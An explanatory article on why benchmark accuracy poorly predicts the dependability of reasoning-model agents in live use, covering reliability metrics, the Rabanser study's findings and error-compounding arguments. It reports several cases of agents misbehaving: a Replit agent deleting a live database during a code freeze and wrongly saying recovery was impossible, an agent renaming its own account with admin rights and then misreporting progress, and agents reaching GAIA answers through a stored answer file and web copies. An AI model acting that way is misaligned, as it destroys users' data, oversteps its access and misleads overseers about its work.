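# The dependability of reasoning models in production

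## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment asks for

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Developers usually report its performance as a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that it solves. Companies also put these models into production, meaning live use, where the models answer customers, change software and prepare insurance paperwork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. What people want in live use is dependability, an older engineering term for the degree to which they can justifiably trust a system's service under stated conditions.

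### From model to agent

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer that builds on it, whereas an ordinary language model starts answering at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then forces an interpretation of every line to fit. The reasoning model takes the lines one at a time, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The extra text takes computing time on every request and doesn't always help, since some chains of thought are irrelevant or repeat themselves without making progress.

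A model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. To fix a bug, for example, the model requests a file, and the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input. The model then writes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the tests. These steps repeat until the harness ends the run.

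Each turn of that loop is a step. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the first step to the last, and the trajectory is the full record of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write this out formally. At step k the model receives a context C, which holds everything so far, and generates a response G, which may include reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls. The environment then returns a result R. For a run of K steps the trajectory is the chain

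C₁, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂, …, G_K, R_K

where C₁ contains the original instructions. The results R belong in the record because the model reads them too. A wrong file listing at step 3 is part of the input at step 4 and at every step after it, at least in harnesses that keep the whole history.

### How a benchmark score comes about

To make a benchmark, researchers collect tasks, define success on each, and write a grader, usually a program, that checks for it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for software agents, has 500 tasks. In each, the agent has to change the code of a public Python project to resolve a real issue. The grader then runs the project's tests. A solution succeeds only if the tests that failed before the change now pass and those that passed before still pass.

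Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for developers, distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a run from the outcome. A booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, so a good grader checks the database.

An agent that solves c of N tasks scores c/N, so solving 450 of 500 tasks gives a score of 90%, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. Strictly, accuracy is the agent's average success rate per run, and estimating it requires running every task many times. In practice, Bjarnason and colleagues observe, most researchers run each task once and report the fraction that succeeded. When they ran the full benchmark ten times for each of several agents, an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across runs. Published comparisons rarely show this variation.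 According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), most are tables with one row per system and one score per row.

A benchmark score also depends on the harness and the grader. When Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first ran on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results, it scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With these defects fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. So a benchmark score estimates average success on one set of tasks, with one harness and one grader. Inexpensive automatic scoring is a large part of why developers can compare models at all, but the scores don't measure how well a model will serve future customers.

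### What changes in live use

The most obvious change in deployment is volume. A system with 98% accuracy that handles 10,000 requests a day fails about 200 times a day, or about 73,000 times a year, even on the generous assumption that the requests are no harder than the benchmark's tasks. If the failures are independent, a customer who sends it 50 requests has only a 36% chance of getting 50 good results (0.98^50). A 500-task benchmark would give the developers only ten failures to learn from, as many as live use would produce in a little over an hour.

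Ten thousand requests is a realistic figure. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed or pilot systems between April and November 2025. About a quarter of the surveyed systems had tens of thousands of daily users or more, and some had over a million.

People screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before including them, and Anthropic advises developers to keep only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. This is sensible for a test, because ambiguous tasks add noise to the score. But nobody screens what users type in deployment. They leave out the order number, ask for two incompatible things, or want something the designers never thought of, and screening has removed much of this kind of difficulty from the benchmark.

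A deployed agent's environment also changes, whereas every run of a well-built benchmark starts from the same clean copy. Other people edit the database the agent works in, tool owners update its tools, and the provider replaces the underlying model every few months. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had fitted their prompts and harnesses so closely to one model's behavior that upgrading to a newer one broke the workflow, so they kept the old model running alongside the new one.

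Live requests also come without an answer key. A software agent's code can be checked by compiling it and running its tests. An agent that prepares insurance approvals has no such check, so its operators learn of a mistake through a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval, perhaps long after the run. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and comparing versions of the system with live users. The interviews suggest that the reason was a shortage of data rather than carelessness, since regulated fields have no public data to build a test from and one team needed months to collect and label its own.

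Finally, mistakes differ in how much harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average gives every failed task the same weight, so a harmless formatting slip counts as much as deleting someone's files. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the running system, and wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur trying out the tool, recovered the data by hand, although the agent had said recovery was impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, this failure would have lowered the score by 0.2 points out of 100.

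### Two agents that both score 90%

Two systems with equal scores could be very different to work with, even if all their mistakes were equally serious. Imagine two agents that handle refund requests, each with an accuracy of 90%. The predictable agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks, say orders that customers paid for in a foreign currency, and always succeeds on the rest. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing each time it attempts any task, even one it has handled correctly before.

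At 10,000 requests a day, each agent fails 1,000 times. A company with the predictable agent can learn within a week or so that foreign currency causes the failures, send those 1,000 requests to its staff, and let the other 9,000 through unchecked. A company with the erratic agent can't divide its requests this way, because every request carries the same risk and one that succeeded yesterday may fail today. To catch the 1,000 failures, its staff would have to check all 10,000 results, which may defeat the purpose of buying the agent.

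Rabanser and colleagues, who propose twelve measures to supplement accuracy, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Repeating each task reveals the difference. If both agents have a 90% success rate and run every task three times, the predictable agent succeeds all three times on 90% of tasks, while the erratic agent does so on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Researchers write the probability that all k runs of a task succeed as pass^k.

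The comparison depends on two assumptions. The first is that staff can recognise in advance the tenth of requests on which the predictable agent fails. If those requests have nothing visible in common, knowing that the agent would fail on them again helps little with a new request. The second is that there is no easy way to check results. Where there is one, as with code and its tests, the erratic agent is the better choice because the company can run it again after a failure. A second attempt reduces failures from 10% to 1% and a third to 0.1%, while the predictable agent fails on foreign currency every time. Most of the office work in the interviews by Pan and colleagues had no such check, so the predictable agent is still preferable there.

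Some real agents are predictable in which tasks they fail, some are not, and some are a mixture. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, included five runs of OpenAI's model Astra, at its low-effort setting, on each of 50 tasks. Astra solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never, for an average of 87.2%. The six tasks it never solved accounted for 30 of its 32 failed runs, so it was almost entirely predictable, at least on these 50 tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in business software, includes a less predictable case. On an expense reimbursement task, the models Opus and Qwen had the same best score over three runs, 0.80 out of 1, but Qwen did not reproduce its score in its other runs. The two models would have looked equal to someone who saw only their best runs.

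### Fault, error and failure

"It failed" is too vague for an incident report, because a failure that appeared at the last step may have started at the second. Engineers of conventional computer systems met this problem long ago, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard vocabulary for it.

A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or suspected cause of an error. The usual order is fault, then error, then failure, but the chain can stop at any point. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never reach the user because a later operation overwrites the wrong value or nothing uses it.

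*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a recorded run in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Turner up in the directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes.

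The fault is the decision to rename an account. The first error is the resulting false name in the user directory. The second, which followed the misdirected message, is the false assumption in the agent's context that Turner had received the question. The failure is that the task ended with no copied repository and no server. By then the fault was about 80 turns old. The symptom was an agent that waited too long, and anyone who started the repair from there would have fixed the wrong thing.

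A benchmark's grader normally checks only the end of this chain. A run in which the agent made and corrected an error counts the same as one without errors. If the agent had got the location after all and started the server, a grader that checked for a repository and a running server would have recorded a success, even though the false name was still in the company's directory.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if engineers can reproduce its activation at will, and elusive if they can't do so systematically. The predictable refund agent has a solid fault. It fails on foreign currency every time, so someone can find the fault and work around it. The erratic agent's faults are elusive. Most of the faults that survive testing in other large, complex software are elusive too, since they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

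A dependable system can still fail. In their second definition, Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. What is acceptable depends on the use. A tool that drafts replies for a clerk to read can fail far more often than one that issues refunds itself. A benchmark score measures how often a model fails on the benchmark's own tasks, but not how severe those failures are. Even if a model makes only ordinary mistakes and never tries to evade a check, people also need to know at least whether it will repeat its successes, how a small mistake affects the rest of a long run, and whether anyone will notice the mistake before it does damage.

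## Dependability as a property separate from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University split dependability into four parts and claim that researchers can measure each separately from accuracy. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it keeps working when someone rewords a request, a data format changes or a tool fails. Predictability means that its stated confidence is a guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, in the group's narrow sense, means that its failures do limited harm. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they conclude that two years of fast progress in accuracy brought only small gains in these four parts.

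The group calls the four parts together "reliability". In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it for an agent, researchers would need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of requests and fixed operating conditions. They have none of these for an agent that browses the web and takes instructions in ordinary language. The four parts are a provisional substitute for that probability that people can measure today. They overlap with dependability as Avižienis and colleagues defined it, but leave out availability (whether the service is running) and maintainability (how easily engineers can repair it), which depend mostly on the provider's servers.

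### Four parts and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues identified the four parts by surveying industries where failures can kill, including aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling. They then defined twelve metrics for agents. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Standards for flight-critical software require deterministic behavior, and a nuclear plant's safety systems have to act reproducibly within tight time limits. The equivalent for agents is consistency, and its main metric is outcome consistency. Researchers run each of T tasks several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed on that task. The score is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²:

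C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The two refund agents both have 90% accuracy, but their scores differ. The predictable agent has p = 1 on nine tenths of tasks and p = 0 on the rest, so every task contributes 1 and its score is 1.00. The erratic agent has p = 0.9 on every task, so its score is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64.

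Those figures hold only if the true success rates are known. With only five runs per task, an erratic agent will often succeed five times in a row by luck, and its expected score rises from 0.64 to about 0.71. Scores from a handful of runs are therefore slightly too high for erratic agents.

The other consistency metrics measure how much the agent varies between runs in how often it uses each type of action, the order of its actions, its cost, and its running time.

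Robustness is modeled on tests of how cars respond to a failed sensor and how aircraft equipment copes with extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. Its three metrics cover tool faults, changes of data format and rewording. Each divides the agent's accuracy under the disturbance by its normal accuracy, with a cap at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Because the metric is a ratio, an agent with low normal accuracy still gets a perfect score if the disturbance doesn't lower it further.

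Predictability has a counterpart in nuclear risk assessment, where engineers list possible failures in advance and estimate the likelihood of each. For agents, calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination measures how well confidence scores rank successes above failures, with 0.5 for pure guessing. The third metric, the Brier score, covers both. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

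Aviation also sets stricter limits on failures with worse consequences, allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The safety metrics follow this approach by measuring how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how much harm the violation could do. The worst violation in a run is weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its customer service runs, and those violations had an average weight of 0.60. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96.

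The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

### How the group tested the agents

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The study uses only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

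The protocol calls for five runs of every task under identical conditions. The group turned off random word choice in models that allow it, so its results may overstate the consistency of agents that need some randomness to reach their best accuracy. After each run, the group asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, checked the records for broken rules.

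GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. One formal question became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The group changed the data formats by renaming fields, such as flight_number to flightNumber, and by rewriting 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM.

For the fault test, the group's software injected a fault into a tool call with probability 0.2, usually a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit error. The test was probably milder than that rate suggests, because in the published pseudocode the injecting software itself retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent encounters the fault only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would encounter a fault in only about a third of its runs.

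### What the tests found

Accuracy rose much more than the overall score did. On τ-bench, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) had an accuracy of 20.5% and an overall score of 0.70, while GPT-5.5 (April 2026) had an accuracy of 79.5% and an overall score of 0.89. Princeton University's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more dependable than their predecessors on GAIA.

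Accuracy and the overall score are not really comparable, though, because even a very weak agent gets about 0.70 overall, mainly because nearly all agents score high on robustness. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench closed 74% of the gap to a perfect score and the overall score closed 63%, a smaller lag than the raw numbers suggest. The lag is clearer on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall score of 0.79 there and a consistency of only 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, so an agent's profile on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its profile on another.

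Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google has the individual scores of four models:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
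| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Rewording the questions lowered accuracy more than tool faults did. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under tool faults, but this is weak evidence because the test was mild. Scores under rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the best overall score on GAIA solved 68.5% of the questions as written, and its rewording score of 0.77 implies that it solved only about 53% when the same questions contained typos and abbreviations. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits this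 kind of loss because an airline agent has few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads the question slightly differently can run a completely different web search.

Calibration improved without a matching improvement in discrimination. On GAIA, calibration rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matches its overall success rate more closely but is a worse guide to which answers are wrong. The older model's scores would therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to send to a human. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved in recent models, including from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

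Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an outcome consistency of 0.73, while the larger and more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.66, though the two were level on GAIA. The group attributes this pattern to larger models knowing more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs. Most agents also varied more in the order of their actions than in which actions they chose. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order.

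Reasoning models were generally more dependable than models without reasoning, but this advantage was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. Reasoning did not significantly improve predictability on GAIA or consistency on τ-bench.

The clearest progress was in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, ten times as often as GPT-5.5. The average weight of a violation was not much lower for GPT-5.5 (0.60 against 0.70), but that comparison is shaky because it relies on an average of about five violations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

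### What the faulty answer keys did

The errors in τ-bench show how much the grader affects a dependability score. Some of the 24 discarded tasks had wrong answer keys, and others had ambiguous instructions. An agent that solves such a task and states high confidence looks overconfident because the grader records a failure.

The group's preprint, an earlier draft of the study, allows a comparison for one model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the original benchmark lists an accuracy of 51.6%, calibration of 0.68 and discrimination of 0.62 on all 50 tasks. The corresponding page for the clean benchmark lists 67.7%, 0.81 and 0.75 for the unchanged agent on the 26 verified tasks. Robustness hardly changed, from 0.95 to 0.96. For OpenAI's older reasoning model o1, predictability similarly rose from 0.64 to 0.75, while robustness slipped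 from 0.94 to 0.93.

GAIA had the opposite defect. The harness stored the correct answer in a file the agent could access, and in many runs the agent went straight to copies of the answers on the web. The group blocked access to both before producing its final results. It also added a component whose absence had made every spreadsheet task fail.

### How separate the scores really are

Calibration is only partly independent of raw capability, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all four parts as independent of it. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its calibration score and its Brier score both equal its accuracy. Both scores therefore rise whenever it solves more tasks, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

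Google's models on τ-bench come close to this case. Three of the four have calibration scores within 0.01 of their accuracy and discrimination barely above guessing. Most of their apparent progress in calibration is progress in accuracy. GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench, with a calibration score of 0.89 and an accuracy of 79.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 stood out on GAIA for confidence close to its actual success rate.

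This affects the headline result because predictability accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference in overall score between the top and bottom agents on the tracker. Some of the small gain in dependability is therefore accuracy counted twice, and the gain separate from accuracy is even smaller.

Outcome consistency has a different problem, which is that an agent gets full marks for failing every time. On GAIA the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 12.9%, shares the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, with three agents that solve more than two thirds of the questions. The τ-bench figures on Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages make it possible to work out what lies behind such scores. They fit three runs of each task rather than the five in the protocol: an accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130.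 With three runs, a task with mixed results contributes 1/9 to the score, which leads to these counts:

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 6 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

The consistency score barely changed between the first agent and the last, even though the number of tasks a customer could trust the agent to repeat rose from at most three to at least 18. The agents did become only slightly more predictable, as the number of unpredictable tasks fell from seven to five. Nearly all the progress came from tasks that the first agent consistently failed and the last consistently completed. Outcome consistency doesn't distinguish steady failure from steady success, so it is misleading unless it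 is read alongside accuracy.

The preprint also miscalculated outcome consistency. Its formula used a variance estimate meant for generalizing from a small sample to a wider population, which is too large by a factor of K/(K − 1) for K runs of a pass-or-fail task. Any task with mixed results scored below zero, and the software rounded the score up to zero. An agent that solved a task four times out of five got the same 0 as one that was close to a coin toss. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36. Four outside readers reported the mistake. The scores of 30% to 75% that the preprint reports for outcome consistency are therefore too low.

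### Would enough accuracy settle the matter?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that greater capability would eventually make a model dependable, in the case where it reaches 100% accuracy. An agent that solves everything is consistent by definition, and it can state full confidence and be right. They consider this case irrelevant to present agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

A separate consistency score adds less information as accuracy rises. The consistency formula takes an average of squares, which is never less than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy a must have a true outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, so agents with that accuracy can still differ widely in consistency. It rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, which leaves little room for difference. The objection that accuracy already captures dependability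 is therefore wrong for agents that score 80% on these benchmarks, but for consistency it would be mostly right at 99%. It is weaker for robustness, because an agent can reach 99% on a benchmark's wording and still fail when customers word their requests differently.

Even 99% accuracy may be too low. In *New Paper*, the article announcing their preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working without supervision need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy where mistakes are serious. At 10,000 requests a day, 99.9% accuracy means ten failures a day, and 99.999% means one every ten days. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach this range, but they present this as a judgment rather than a result.

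They also concede that progress on dependability, though slower, isn't necessarily slow. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect dependability in about three years. They don't expect it to, because they expect each tenfold cut in the remaining failures to be as hard as the last. They can't test this with their data, because none of their agents is close to the level of dependability where the difference would show.

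### Whether more is always better

Another objection is that some of these qualities are undesirable in some jobs. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but useless. A support agent that always takes the same steps is easy to audit, but it may cope worse with an obstacle than one that tries different routes. The group replies that users can weight each quality separately or leave it out.

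This is reasonable, but it makes the single overall score hard to defend. A review on PREreview, a platform for public reviews of preprints, recommends the study but objects to its equal weights, since a bank would care far more about harmful violations than about varying running costs. The reviewer also asks whether some of the metrics are correlated, in which case the average counts the same quality twice. The review adds that the harm ratings depend on an AI judge whose dependability nobody has established. A company choosing an agent for refunds would do better to ignore the average and look at the three or four metrics relevant to refunds.

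### A narrow base

These findings come from two benchmarks. τ-bench has 26 tasks, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, and small differences between agents on it mean very little. Neither benchmark involves medicine, law or work that lasts for days.

The group also used only one harness per benchmark, and changing the harness can affect results more than moving to a newer generation of models. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page reports 33% accuracy for the model on CORE-Bench, which tests the ability to reproduce research results, with the general-purpose harness that the group also used for GAIA. The same page reports 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Nobody has published the twelve metrics for both harnesses, so it is unknown whether consistency and robustness would shift as much as accuracy did. Rabanser and colleagues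 plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The results are also getting old. In late November 2026 the tracker still had the same 15 agents, none newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the group had not evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The finding that dependability lags behind accuracy is based on models released up to May 2026, and it is not yet known whether it holds for later ones.

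## The argument that small errors compound over many steps

A 99% success rate on single steps looks high, but an agent may need a hundred correct steps to finish one task. If nothing repairs a mistake along the way, it will finish only 37% of the time (0.99^100). This calculation is the core of the best-known argument that language models can't do long tasks dependably. The argument has four premises:

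- Each step succeeds with some probability p.
- That probability is the same at every step.
- Steps are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances of another.
- No error is ever repaired, so one wrong step means a failed task.

If each step of an n-step task succeeds independently with probability p, and the task succeeds only when every step does, then the task succeeds with probability p^n. As long as p is below 1, this probability approaches zero as n grows.

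Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument famous. His version applies to autoregressive language models, which generate each token (a word or word fragment) from the ones before it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces this argument to a 2022 position paper by LeCun. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites his slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, one of which was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In a social media post reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

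LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the assumption that errors are independent is a strong one, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). He also stated the assumption on a slide he showed in September 2025, where he still described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

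For agents, steps are a more useful unit than tokens, because someone can check the result of a step. The choice of unit also changes how alarming the error rate looks. A 200-token step that fails 1% of the time has a token error rate of only 0.005% under LeCun's formula.

### How long a task the formula allows

The formula also works in reverse, to find the longest task that an agent completes with a chosen probability s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

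n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps until task success falls to 50% | Steps until task success falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Few businesses would accept an agent that fails half the time, so the last column matters more to them than the middle one. Its task lengths are only about 15% of those in the middle column. At 99% per step, an agent can run about ten steps before its success rate falls to 90%. This is close to how companies use agents. Wang and colleagues report that, in a survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

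Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to make an optimistic argument. When p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can do. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% increases the 50% length from 34 steps to 69, and a further half a point increases it to 138. Three such doublings would appear on a benchmark of short tasks as gains of one point, then half a point, then a quarter, and someone who looked only at that benchmark might conclude that progress was running out.

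Their experiments give some idea of the size of this effect. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then asked for the sum of the values of listed words. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it measures how long a model can carry out simple instructions. In a single reply, OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If the formula holds, those results correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.81% per word. GPT-5 could do a task 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, even though a short quiz would hardly distinguish them.

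Sinha and colleagues treat the formula as an illustration, and data from the same study contradict its premise that p stays constant. When the words arrived one per turn, the open model Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones.

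### Some steps are much harder than others

That premise also fails when each step is a separate model call. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models this way on two puzzles, with the best strategy written in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any move, in puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of colored pieces have to swap places, most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to drop a piece when copying a long row of identical ones.

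The average success rate per step doesn't show how much the steps vary in difficulty, which affects how often an agent completes a task. Suppose 100 steps have an average success rate of 99%. If they are all equally hard, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. If 98 steps always succeed and two succeed half the time, the average is still 99%, but the agent completes the task 25% of the time. If one step always fails and the rest always succeed, the agent never completes it. For a given average, uneven steps always lower the chance of an error-free run. They may be easier to fix, though, because an engineer can redesign two bad steps or hand them to a person, which isn't practical for a hundred.

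Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use the unevenness to argue for optimism. They divide the tokens of a long text into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest, which grammar and context make nearly automatic. The chance of a correct text is then roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, the original formula gives a success rate of 0.004%. The success rate rises to 60% if only 50 of the tokens have that error rate and the other 950 have an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

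How fast success declines then depends on how k grows with the length of the text. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of important decisions, additional length has almost no effect on success. But the assumption that k stops growing is the weakest part of the case. In the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues rely on, about 9% of tokens depended on distant context. If that share stayed constant, k would grow in proportion to n and success would still decline exponentially, only more slowly. They acknowledge that their model combines other people's results and that nobody has measured all its quantities on one benchmark.

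### Errors that share a cause

If failures share a cause, they tend to occur in the same runs. The predictable refund agent, which always fails on orders in a foreign currency, completes 90% of its orders whether an order takes five steps or fifty. Or suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and succeeds 98% of the time per step on the other half. It averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance of success. Differences between tasks therefore raise overall success above p^n, while differences between the steps of one task lower it.

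*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether steps fail independently. Its tasks require an agent to make a series of calls to simulated web services, either in single subtasks or in chains of up to 20 subtasks. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete 35% of the chains of 20. It completed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the nine sets of chains without suspected defects, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the observed rate was 74.4%. For chains of two, the predicted and observed rates were almost identical.

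Part of this gap comes from the grading. For a chain, the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier results that later ones depend on, so it misses some mistakes that would count in a single subtask. The rest probably comes from shared causes, since a model that can handle the early part of a simulated service can usually handle the later part too. Failures were concentrated, with just two of the simulated environments accounting for 167 of the 169 runs in which the agent did all the work correctly and then submitted a wrong or incomplete final answer. The figure for GPT-5.5 is imprecise because it comes from 55 runs in 11 environments, but even the lower end of its 90% interval, 45.5%, is well above the predicted 35%.

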